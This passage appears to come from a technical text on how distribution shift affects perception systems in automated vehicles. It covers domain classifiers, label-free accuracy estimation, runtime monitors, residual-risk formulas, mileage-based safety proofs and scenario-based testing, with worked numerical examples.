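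The figure is rough, because the count of nine events could easily have been five or fifteen by chance. The team must also keep these encounters out of the training data, or the detector may recognise them only because it was trained on them.

Such an estimate applies to one version of the detector. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update could invalidate earlier driving experience. An update can change whether the detector finds cyclists in fog, though not how often they appear there. The team can replay the recordings through the new version and count the misses again if the car still has the same cameras.

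## What unlabelled inputs can reveal about shift

To count surprises or singletons, someone has to look at each encounter and decide what it shows. Before release, developers often have only unlabelled recordings from the site where the system will operate. The shuttle team could collect a million images of its loop within a few days, but people would need months to mark every pedestrian in them.

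Engineers can use unlabelled images from a deployment site to test whether they differ from the development data, to estimate how often the detector will be wrong there, and to try out the monitors that will check the system's inputs in operation.

### Telling the two sets of images apart

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. Engineers take equal numbers of development and site images and train a second network, called a domain classifier, to tell which set an image came from. They train it on half of each set and test it on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so it should be right about 50% of the time.

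With 4,000 test images, guessing scores between about 48.5% and 51.5% in 95% of cases, so a score of 55% is strong evidence of a difference. This assumes the images are independent. If frames from one drive end up in both halves, the classifier can score well by recognising the street, so engineers should keep each drive in one half. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a free toolbox that includes this kind of test for medical images.

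The score also says something about the size of the difference. Let Δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. The best possible domain classifier is then right with probability

a = ½ + ½ · Δ.

If the two distributions never produce the same image, Δ is 1 and the classifier can reach 100% accuracy. A real classifier may score below the best possible accuracy, which makes the estimate of Δ too low.

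The size of the difference does not show how harmful it is. If one in ten pedestrians appeared at the edge of SMIRK's images instead of one in 174, and nothing else changed, Δ would be only 0.094, and even the best domain classifier would be right just 54.7% of the time. A speck of dust in the same corner of every site image could raise the classifier's accuracy to nearly 100% without affecting the detector.

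Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a difference is harmful by labelling only the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the site, then measuring the original network's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than a full test. Since these are the site's least familiar images, the result is a warning sign rather than an estimate of the average error rate.

The researchers also compared the original network's outputs on the two sets, instead of the images. This worked best overall in their experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs. A speck of dust that doesn't change the network's outputs doesn't affect the comparison, but a harmful shift can also go undetected. For example, a detector that finds 99 of 100 pedestrians in the development images and only 99 of 124 in the site images draws 99 boxes on both sets. Rabanser and colleagues accept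 that such cases are easy to construct but suspect they are very unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately. That is less reassuring for a pedestrian detector, because its output when it misses the only pedestrian on a street is the same as its output for an empty street.

### A bound on the error at a new site

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a formula in 2010 that connects the difference between two sets of inputs to the error rate. For a network f that gives yes-or-no answers, it states that

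R(P_op) ≤ R(P_dev) + ½ · d(P_dev, P_op) + λ.

R(P_dev) is the error rate of f on the development distribution, which engineers can estimate from labelled test data.

The distance d depends on a family of networks, such as all those engineers could get by changing the parameters of f. Any two networks in the family disagree on some share of the development images and some share of the site images. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of networks, is ½ · d. Measuring disagreement does not require correct labels, so engineers can in principle estimate this term from unlabelled recordings. In practice they often use a domain classifier instead of searching through all the pairs.

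The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of development error and site error that any single network in the family could achieve. If one network could do well in both places, λ is small. Engineers would need labels from the site to measure λ.

To prove this, let g be the network that achieves λ. At the site, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. f and g disagree at the site at most ½ · d more often than on the development images, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½ · d gives the bound.

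For the pedestrians at the edge of SMIRK's images, R(P_dev) is 0.14% and ½ · d could be as large as Δ, which is 9.4%. Even with λ at zero, the bound would be about 9.6%. This bound is correct, but it is more than four times the calculated miss rate of 2.2% and exceeds SMIRK's requirement of 7%. For a safety case, λ is the bigger problem, because a developer without site labels has to assume that it is small.

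### Identical images with different correct answers

Take the earlier example of a train whose camera records a familiar pattern of signal lamps across a border. The railway company has plenty of recordings from the other side but no labels. The pattern appears in 4% of images in both countries, and the company's network always reads it as "proceed". Now compare two possible worlds:

- In world A, the pattern means "proceed" in both countries, and the network's error rate abroad is 1%.
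- In world B, the pattern means "stop" abroad. The network is wrong every time it appears, and the error rate is 5%.

The labelled images from home, the unlabelled images from abroad and the network are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 1% is four percentage points too low in world B. An estimate of 3% is off by two points in either world, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error, however many images the company collects. A domain classifier would score 50% in both worlds if the images otherwise matched. The difference shows up only in λ, which is at least 4% in world B because no network can give the same image two different answers. The company can find out which world it is in by reading the other railway's rulebook.

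*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. With no restriction on the classifier, labelled development data and unlabelled site data determine its accuracy at the site only when assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P_op(y | x). Covariate shift without loss of support and label shift are two such assumptions, but they can give different accuracy estimates for the same images.

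In the earlier drone example, suppose 0.4% of patches were blurred in the development data and 2.2% are blurred at the site, and the detector treats every blurred patch as empty ground. Under covariate shift, half of the blurred patches still show a person, so the detector is wrong on 1.1% of all patches. Under label shift, 92% of them show a person, so it is wrong on 2.0%.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the correct answers while keeping the inputs the same. The study used short written requests rather than images. A network sorted the requests by purpose, and a gate passed on only the answers that seemed reliable. The target was for at least 90% of the answers passed on to be correct.

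The first test raised the share of requests that fitted none of the network's categories to 30%, and the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. This change is visible in the inputs, so importance weighting could help. With exact weights, 93.5% of the answers were correct, but the gate answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated by a domain classifier, it answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those answers were correct, below the target.

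Priye and colleagues then left the requests unchanged and turned some of the network's confident, correct answers into errors. Every weight P_op(x)/P_dev(x) is then 1, so weighting has no effect. When they changed 5% of these answers, the gate needed new labels to get back to 91.3% correct, and it answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, it stopped answering. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

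Even a small number of labels from the site can help before release. If people label 500 randomly chosen site images and the network is wrong on 25, its error rate is about 5%, give or take about one percentage point. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which labels are randomly wrong at the same rate for every kind of input. A small labelled sample is enough to estimate that rate, whereas a network retrained on the same sample might fit the random errors. Without site labels, a developer could still guarantee that the system's answer includes the correct class by listing every class, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, but a planner could not use that answer.

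### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

Many real shifts are milder than a change in the meaning of a signal, and a network is often less confident on images it gets wrong. Garg and colleagues use this in a method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Run the network on labelled development images that it was not trained on, and record its error rate.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of these images below it equals the error rate.
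3. Run the network on the unlabelled site images.
4. Take the share of site images below the threshold as the estimated error rate at the site.

Suppose the network is wrong on 200 of 5,000 development images. Engineers set the confidence threshold so that 200 of these images fall below it, for instance at 0.71. They need not be the 200 images the network got wrong, because the method only matches the totals. If 1,800 of 20,000 site images have a confidence below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 9%.

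Garg and colleagues tested the method on shifts including artificial image corruptions, newly collected versions of old data sets and unfamiliar subgroups within known classes. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method fails when the network is confident in a wrong answer. If a network classifies an unfamiliar sign as a familiar one with 95% confidence, the method counts the image as correct. The method also requires one answer per image. A pedestrian detector that misses someone may draw no box, which leaves no confidence score to compare with the threshold.

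A simpler estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence. The confidence is calibrated if the network is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise at every other level. The average then equals the network's accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) stresses that the scores have to be calibrated on current data and that drift erodes the calibration. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models into one score before applying a threshold, so that the estimate does not depend on one network's confidence alone.

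Engineers can also count how often two networks disagree. If they assign different classes to 6% of site images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their average error rate is at least 3%. This lower limit holds for any shift, but the actual error rate may be higher because both networks can make the same mistake, and networks trained on the same recordings probably often do.

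To estimate accuracy from agreement, engineers have to assume that the two fall together. One method divides a network's agreement with other networks on new data by their agreement on familiar data, then multiplies the result by the network's accuracy on familiar data. If that accuracy is 95% and agreement drops from 96% to 80%, the estimated accuracy on new data is 79%. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used this method to compare models on images of blood cells. The estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' true scores, compared with 0.27 for accuracy on familiar images. These results come from a balanced mix of cell types. Another label-free measure did just as well there but failed consistently when the mix changed, and the study found no label-free selection method that had proved robust to such changes.

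Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate accuracy with an event tree, a diagram that splits into possible events and gives each branch a probability. Their simplest tree first divides inputs into familiar and shifted ones, then each group into correct and wrong predictions. An out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that seem unlike the training data, supplies the share of shifted inputs. It makes mistakes, so the method corrects its count:

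p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the detector flags 34% of inputs, catches 90% of shifted ones and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones, the estimated share of shifted inputs is p = (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 20%. If the perception system is 95% accurate on familiar inputs and 60% accurate on shifted ones, its estimated overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

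On five sets of images, the estimates were typically off by one to ten percentage points. This improves on the ordinary test score when shifts are severe. On wildlife photographs, for example, accuracy fell from 91% to 31% at unfamiliar camera locations, and the ordinary test score would not have reflected the drop. When shifted inputs were rare, the method usually did no better than the ordinary score. Even an error of one percentage point would be too large for estimating a miss rate as low as SMIRK's.

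The 60% figure in the example has to come from labelled data with a shift similar to the one at the site. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also tested a network that outlines growths in images of the colon. It was right on 74% of images from one unfamiliar source but only 33% from another. If engineers had measured accuracy on the first source and the second then made up 20% of inputs, their accuracy estimate would be about eight points too high. The researchers also used the best out-of-distribution detector for each data set, which a developer could not identify without labelled shifted data.

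### Monitors and their two kinds of error

Runtime monitors determine how a vehicle should respond to each input or moment, which an average error rate cannot do. An ODD monitor checks whether conditions are within written limits, such as those on rainfall or position, often using sensors other than the camera. An out-of-distribution monitor scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A sensor-health monitor checks for dirt, glare, blur or a failing camera.

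A missed alarm occurs when the monitor accepts an input that the system cannot handle safely, and a false alarm when it rejects one that the system would have handled correctly. The two rates are

missed-alarm rate = unsafe inputs accepted / all unsafe inputs,

false-alarm rate = safe inputs rejected / all safe inputs.

A stricter threshold reduces missed alarms but causes more false ones. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify both rates, for example a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common unsafe inputs are. If 1% of inputs are unsafe, a monitor that misses 5% of unsafe inputs and flags 5% of safe ones raises about five false alarms for every correct one.

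Out-of-distribution monitors differ in what they measure. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compared several on the same five data sets. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of shifted and familiar inputs that they classify correctly, for which guessing scores 50%:

| What the score uses | Wildlife cameras | Objects in new surroundings | Objects from other cameras | Photos, art and clip art | Colon images |
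|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's highest confidence | 69% | 90% | 63% | 52% | – |
| Probability of the image under a model of the training images | 57% | 52% | 89% | 52% | 55% |
| Distance to the nearest training image | 89% | 70% | 88% | 54% | 75% |

The score in the middle row works well when the camera changes but hardly at all when the surroundings do, possibly because it responds mainly to the texture and colours of the whole image. Confidence falls only when the network's output is spread across several classes, which may not happen with an unfamiliar object. The distance score uses the network's internal representation of the image, so it can miss details that the network learned to ignore. A team that chose its monitor and threshold using photographs from a new camera could therefore get an excellent test result from a monitor that is nearly useless for detecting new surroundings.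 The networks also differed between data sets, which may account for part of the variation.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They removed over a third of the original training images because they lay outside the operational design domain (ODD). They then trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

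The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the permitted approach, a cone that starts three nautical miles out. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and amount of detail, and rejected values that would have been extreme among the training images. The third monitor compared values inside the network with those from correct detections in training. Hodge and colleagues consider it a drawback that all monitors of this kind are closely tied to the network they check.

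The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. In this table, all columns except the last are percentages of all test images:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
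| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress how well they complement each other. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%. Only the monitor of internal values was much better than chance at picking out errors. The ODD monitor has another purpose, since an aircraft outside its permitted approach should not rely on the network even if its output is correct.

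A second experiment added blur, fog, brightness and noise to the test images. With medium defocus blur, the network failed on 42.1% of images, and the monitor of image properties caught every error because it rejected every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, but the same monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images. The monitor of internal values did worst with strong noise, where the network failed on 81.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on 4.7% of all images.

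Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, so better ones may reject fewer. Their ODD monitor could not check weather or light, because the synthetic images came without that information.

### Dirty lenses on farm machines

Results look much better when the monitor has a narrower task. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents an image-quality monitor for automated farm machines, whose cameras collect dust, mud and rain. The monitor estimates from each image whether the perception system can still work well enough, and reports the function as unsafe if confidence falls below a minimum. In a test on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, overexposed or covered in raindrops,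 it correctly classified between 97.6% and 98.9% as safe or unsafe.

At those rates it was wrong on roughly 18 to 38 images. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed alarms, which could lead to a collision, from false alarms, which would only stop the machine. All the images also belonged to one of five known conditions, so the result might be different with a cracked lens or a leaf stuck to the camera.

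NHTSA's question to Tesla about fog and glare concerns a similar monitor at much higher speeds.

### Asking a language model whether the vehicle is inside its ODD

ODD limits such as "no roadworks" are harder to check than rainfall or position, and training a separate detector for each one would take a great deal of data. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which process images and text together, could check such limits without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and damaged surfaces. The models had to name the main condition in each image.

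When the prompt simply listed the conditions, the model named the right one in 40% of images. This recall rose to 73% when the prompt divided the task among five "experts" and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73%, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and the smaller Molmo-72B 45%.

Ünal and colleagues judge 73% too low for a monitor that works alone in a vehicle, but high enough to be useful for checking a route in advance, when people can correct mistakes. The best prompt also used more than 24,000 units of text per image, which is slow and expensive in a moving car. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

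Each image had only one correct label, so this test could not measure false alarms. A model that listed all 232 conditions for every image would have had perfect recall. On another data set with fewer, more common kinds of object, Gemini found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o's balance, because a false alarm can make the vehicle stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

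### Time to react and the price of stopping

An alarm reduces risk only if it comes early enough and the system has something safer to do. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers the three nautical miles of Dario and colleagues' approach cone in 90 seconds. An alarm at the start leaves plenty of time to climb away and try again. At the inner end of the cone, the runway is about 2.4 seconds away. Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system acts, but waiting for each extra image leaves less time to respond.

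The right fallback depends on the cause of the alarm. If a camera fails, a backup sensor may be able to take over. If the object belongs to no category the network was trained on, Ferreira and colleagues advise against a fallback that relies on getting a better prediction, since none of the network's possible outputs would be correct. A farm machine in an empty field can stop, but a car on a freeway may have to slow down and find a safe place, which requires the perception system that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to plan for alarms during design, including who responds and what happens afterwards.

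Unlabelled site recordings are especially useful for estimating how often alarms will interrupt service. Suppose the shuttle team runs its monitor on 200 hours of recordings from the loop, and the monitor raises an alarm in 60 of the 12,000 minutes. At that rate, a shuttle operating 4,000 hours a year would stop about 1,200 times, compared with about 80 stops for heavy rain. A reviewer could judge in an afternoon which of the 60 alarms were justified. If 54 were false, about 1,080 of the yearly stops would be unnecessary.

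The team can't measure missed alarms as easily. To find them, someone would have to watch the other 11,940 minutes of recordings and compare them with the detector's output. Even then, the 200 hours may contain none of the rare situations the team installed the monitor to detect, so any estimate of the total risk has to include an allowance for the alarms the monitor would miss.

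## Estimating the residual risk at release

To decide on a release, a developer has to combine the failure rate in familiar situations, the probability of unseen ones and the monitor's missed alarms into one estimate. The earlier formula for a miss rate, R = (1 − m) · R_seen + m · R_unseen, becomes

H = (1 − m) · h_s + m · q · h_u.

H is the probability that an encounter ends in a hazardous error, one that makes the vehicle behave dangerously. m is the share of encounters that the data do not support. The monitor wrongly accepts a share q of these, and h_u is the share of those accepted encounters that end in a hazardous error. For supported encounters, h_s is the share that end in a hazardous error.

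### Known and unknown situations in one sum

Suppose, for illustration, that the data cover 97% of encounters and that one in 10,000 of these ends in a hazardous error. Suppose also that the monitor misses 20% of the other 3%, and that 20% of those misses are hazardous.

- Supported encounters contribute 0.97 × 0.0001 = 0.000097.
- Unseen encounters contribute 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0012.

The total is about 0.0013, or 13 hazardous errors per 10,000 encounters, and 93% of it comes from the 3% of encounters that are unseen. The table changes one input at a time:

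| Input | Range | Hazardous errors per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate when supported (h_s) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 12 to 22 |
| Share of unseen encounters (m) | 1% to 6% | 5 to 25 |
| Monitor's miss rate (q) | 5% to 80% | 4 to 49 |
| Hazard rate when unseen and accepted (h_u) | 1% to 100% | 1.6 to 61 |

A perfect detector on all supported encounters would lower the total by only 7%, while halving any one of m, q or h_u would lower it by 46%. These three quantities differ in how uncertain they are. Good-Turing estimates can narrow the range for m, but q and h_u depend on what the unseen situations look like, so their ranges are wider. In this example, h_u is the largest source of uncertainty.

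The team also has to measure h_u among the unseen encounters that the monitor accepts. Suppose 20% of all unseen encounters would be hazardous without a monitor, and the monitor misses 20% of all unseen encounters. If the missed encounters are exactly the hazardous ones, h_u is 100% and the unseen part rises to 0.006, whereas the unseen part is zero if the monitor catches every hazardous one. A detector and a monitor trained on the same images could well fail on the same encounters.

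The formula also assumes that every alarm leads to a safe outcome. If one fallback stop in 1,000 is hazardous, correct alarms add 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.000024 to the residual risk, and false alarms add more.

### From an acceptable risk to a release decision

To turn H into harm, the developer multiplies it by the number of encounters per hour and the expected injuries per hazardous error. The developer then compares the result with a limit, which ISO calls the acceptance criterion. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the system meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set length.

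Betschinske and colleagues go through the steps of ISO 21448 in order. Developers specify the function and list the dangerous ways the vehicle could behave. They drop a behaviour from the list if the hazards it causes are generally controllable or harmless, and set acceptance criteria for the rest. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and modify the system or restrict its use until safety seems achievable.

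They choose the tests only after this. For known hazardous scenarios, they test the sensing, planning and actuators, then the integrated system. For unknown ones, the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. The results must show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. A final review of all this evidence leads to a recommendation on release. The standard does not set a minimum confidence level, so two developers could follow the same steps and require very different amounts of evidence.

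### Proof by mileage

In field operational testing, engineers drive the system on public roads and count how often it behaves dangerously. These drives include unknown situations without anyone having to list them, because the car meets them as often as they occur on its routes.

Suppose deaths occur independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of no deaths in d miles is then e^(−λd). If the true rate were above a limit A, this probability would be below e^(−Ad). The engineers choose d so that it is at most α, which gives

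d = −ln(α) / A.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

A car as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing this test. A car with half the human death rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74% of the time. A test that allows for one death has to be 435 million miles long. The engineers must decide in advance whether to allow for one because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a failed test gives a dangerous car another chance to pass by luck.

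Accepting a lower confidence level shortens the test. Betschinske and colleagues report that the example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. The formula gives a factor of 4.2, and 4.6 would fit a starting confidence of 63%. Betschinske and colleagues regard lowering the confidence level without a good reason as a major threat to the validity of the result.

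Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, which almost equals the historical figure. Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles are not comparable, because human drivers prevented an unknown number of crashes. Even for driverless miles, the formula requires the number of deaths as well as the distance, and it assumes that all the miles come from one experiment with one unchanging car.

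Waymo finished installing its new freeway software on 29 June, so its cars had driven almost none of those miles with it. If a company counted only 20 million death-free miles since a major update, it could use the formula to rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Discarding all older miles is too strict if the update changed little, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour significantly. No accepted formula gives the share of older miles that still counts.

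Routes and conditions cause the same problem. If 5% of 275 million death-free miles were on freeways, the freeway miles alone would rule out only freeway rates above 22 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, still consider a constant rate a useful approximation, although updates and changing surroundings can alter the rate.

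### Starting from partial knowledge

Engineers usually have evidence about a car before its first test mile, from its design, its components and earlier models. Bayesian statistics lets them express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference for systems that must be extremely reliable. Engineers using this method state only the part of the prior they can defend, then report the least favourable result from all the priors that fit that part.

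Suppose the limit is one death per 100 million miles, and the engineers are 90% sure that the true rate is at most a tenth of that. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the limit and the other 10% just above the limit, where a car that is too dangerous is hardest to detect. The chance of a death-free record is e^(−0.1) = 0.905 in the first case and e^(−1) = 0.368 in the second. The probability that the car meets the limit is now

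0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 96%.

The mileage formula would require about 300 million miles for 95% confidence. With this prior knowledge, 83 million miles are enough for a 95% probability. But if the engineers had been only 50% sure at the start, 100 million miles would raise that to 71%, and they would need 327 million to reach 95%.

The example no longer works after a single death. The stated belief allows a prior that puts the whole 90% on a rate of exactly zero, and a death rules that rate out. To learn anything from a record with deaths, the engineers would also have to state how low the rate can plausibly be.

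Most of the saving in distance comes from the initial 90%, which is based largely on development data. If distribution shift has made those data misleading, the error carries through to the release decision. Zhao and colleagues call finding suitable priors for automated vehicles an open problem. Until there is an accepted way to convert expert knowledge into a prior, Betschinske and colleagues advise treating all rates as equally likely at the start, which gives the same distance as the mileage formula.

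### Building the estimate from scenarios

Scenario-based estimation divides driving into categories, such as another car cutting in, and calculates the risk of each. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, first identify the categories that belong to the ODD and count how often each occurs per hour in recordings. They then simulate the system in many variations of each category and estimate how often it crashes and how often people are injured. In simplified form,

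risk = exposure × probability of a crash × probability of injury in a crash.

If cars cut in five times an hour, one cut-in per million ends in a crash and one crash in ten causes an injury, the risk is 5 × 0.000001 × 0.1 injuries per hour, or one injury per two million hours. If a human can take over, the risk is this result times the share of injuries that the human fails to prevent. Adding up the risks for all categories of situation gives an upper limit for the total, because some categories overlap.

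The simulations concentrate on near-crashes because ordinary variations would produce very few crashes. Each result gets a weight that corrects for this focus, as in the day and night example.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, calculated how uncertain such an estimate is. They used 63 hours of recordings from 20 drivers on a fixed route and tested a simple adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with no human stepping in. The last column is one standard deviation:

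| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | ±0.033 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.71 | 0.19% | 0.0089 | ±0.0066 |
| Slower car ahead | 4.62 | 0.92% | 0.043 | ±0.024 |

De Gelder and Op den Camp chose this controller for its simplicity, so its crash rates are no guide to a modern system, but their analysis of the uncertainty is more useful. To measure the uncertainty caused by limited recordings, they repeatedly resampled the recorded scenes with replacement and recalculated the crash probability. This uncertainty was 11 to 38 times as large as the uncertainty from running only 10,000 simulations. Recording more driving would therefore have reduced the total uncertainty much more than running more simulations.

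After almost 37 hours of recording, the car approached another at 27.9 metres per second while the other was travelling at only 11.5. This single scene visibly raised the estimated risk of approaching slower cars, because most simulated crashes happen at such extreme values.

Two places can also have similar exposure to a situation but differ in how it unfolds. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, by Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, reports that cars cut in about 63 times per 1,000 kilometres in the Netherlands and 64 times in Germany. But the most common gap was 0.65 seconds in the Dutch recordings and 0.85 seconds in the German ones. The German data contain only 161 cut-ins, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, a German estimate based on exposure alone would seem to apply in the Netherlands, even though the car would have less time to react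 there.

These uncertainty figures cover variation within the three categories, but not categories that nobody has included. An event that happens once every 100 hours has a 53% chance of not appearing in 63 hours of recordings. If the cruise control crashed every time, this event would add 0.01 crashes per hour, more than all the cut-ins together.

### Three sensors in a traffic jam

BMW used a related approach for an automated driving system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how the developers estimated the risk of each hazard scenario and added up the results before release. The published numbers are illustrative.

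In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera missed no pedestrians, the lidar missed one and the radar missed two. With an allowance for the small sample, their miss rates are about 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 0.000011. Testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times as many encounters.

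Werling and colleagues state that this first analysis assumes independence. Distribution shift can easily break that assumption. If dense spray blinds two of the sensors at once in one encounter per 1,000, the car fails about 90 times as often as calculated. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 test encounters include no such case.

Such a calculation can still guide the design. In another example, the estimated risk from vehicles intruding into the car's lane was about seven times the risk limit for the whole system. Simulations suggested that the car's own speed was the main cause, and fleet data showed that the intruders came from congested neighbouring lanes. The developers therefore capped how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They set the cap to keep the estimated risk within the system's limit without making the system less available to drivers.

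### Why passing every scenario is not a risk estimate

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing as companies now practise it lacks a statistical basis. Even if a system has been tested in 100% of its scenarios by some measure of coverage, its probability of crashing in a random scenario remains unknown. To calculate it, testers need the failure rate in each category and the share of operation that the category makes up:

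θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ.

Scenario testing is more likely than random driving to reveal faults in rare categories of scene, but less likely to reveal faults in common ones, which often matter more for the total risk. Suppose a team divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 categories, and a fault causes a failure in 1% of the scenes in one category. The 100 tests of that category have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If the category makes up 0.1% of ordinary driving, 10,000 randomly chosen scenes would include about ten from it and have a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If it makes up 10% of driving, random scenes would almost certainly reveal the fault.

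A risk estimate from simulation also depends on how well the simulator matches the road. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 17 near-misses in 500 real scenes (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails their test of agreement between simulated and real results. After an improvement, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenes (2.9%) and passes. A run of 50,000 simulated scenes then gives a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, with 95% confidence.

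That narrow range applies to the simulator. Based on the 500 real scenes alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulation cannot narrow this range without independent evidence that the simulator is accurate. Crashes are much rarer than near-misses, so 500 real scenes would probably contain none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a method for rare failures to future work.

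### Can anything replace test driving?

Because proving safety by mileage takes so long, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce field operational testing, in research funded by the car supplier Continental. For each, they judged whether the reduction in testing can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing and how much engineers must know about the system's inner workings. They describe these judgements as subjective. They found substantial shortcomings in all ten and no alternative that could fully replace test driving.

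One of the more developed methods uses the fact that dangerous behaviour usually does no harm. In ISO 21448's example, an emergency braking system is first allowed to brake without reason at most as often as human drivers cause rear-end collisions. That limit treats every false braking as a collision. If another car is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to stop in one out of five of those cases, only one false braking in 50 causes a collision. The acceptable rate is then 50 times as high, and the test can be one-fiftieth as long. The two fractions are based on particular traffic and would have to be checked again in a city where cars follow more closely.

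Another method, extreme value analysis, estimates the frequency of crashes from the distribution of near-misses. It has needed much less driving than counting crashes, but the results depend strongly on how engineers measure closeness to a crash. It also has to extrapolate from milder versions of the same danger, and a sudden, unfamiliar failure may not have any.

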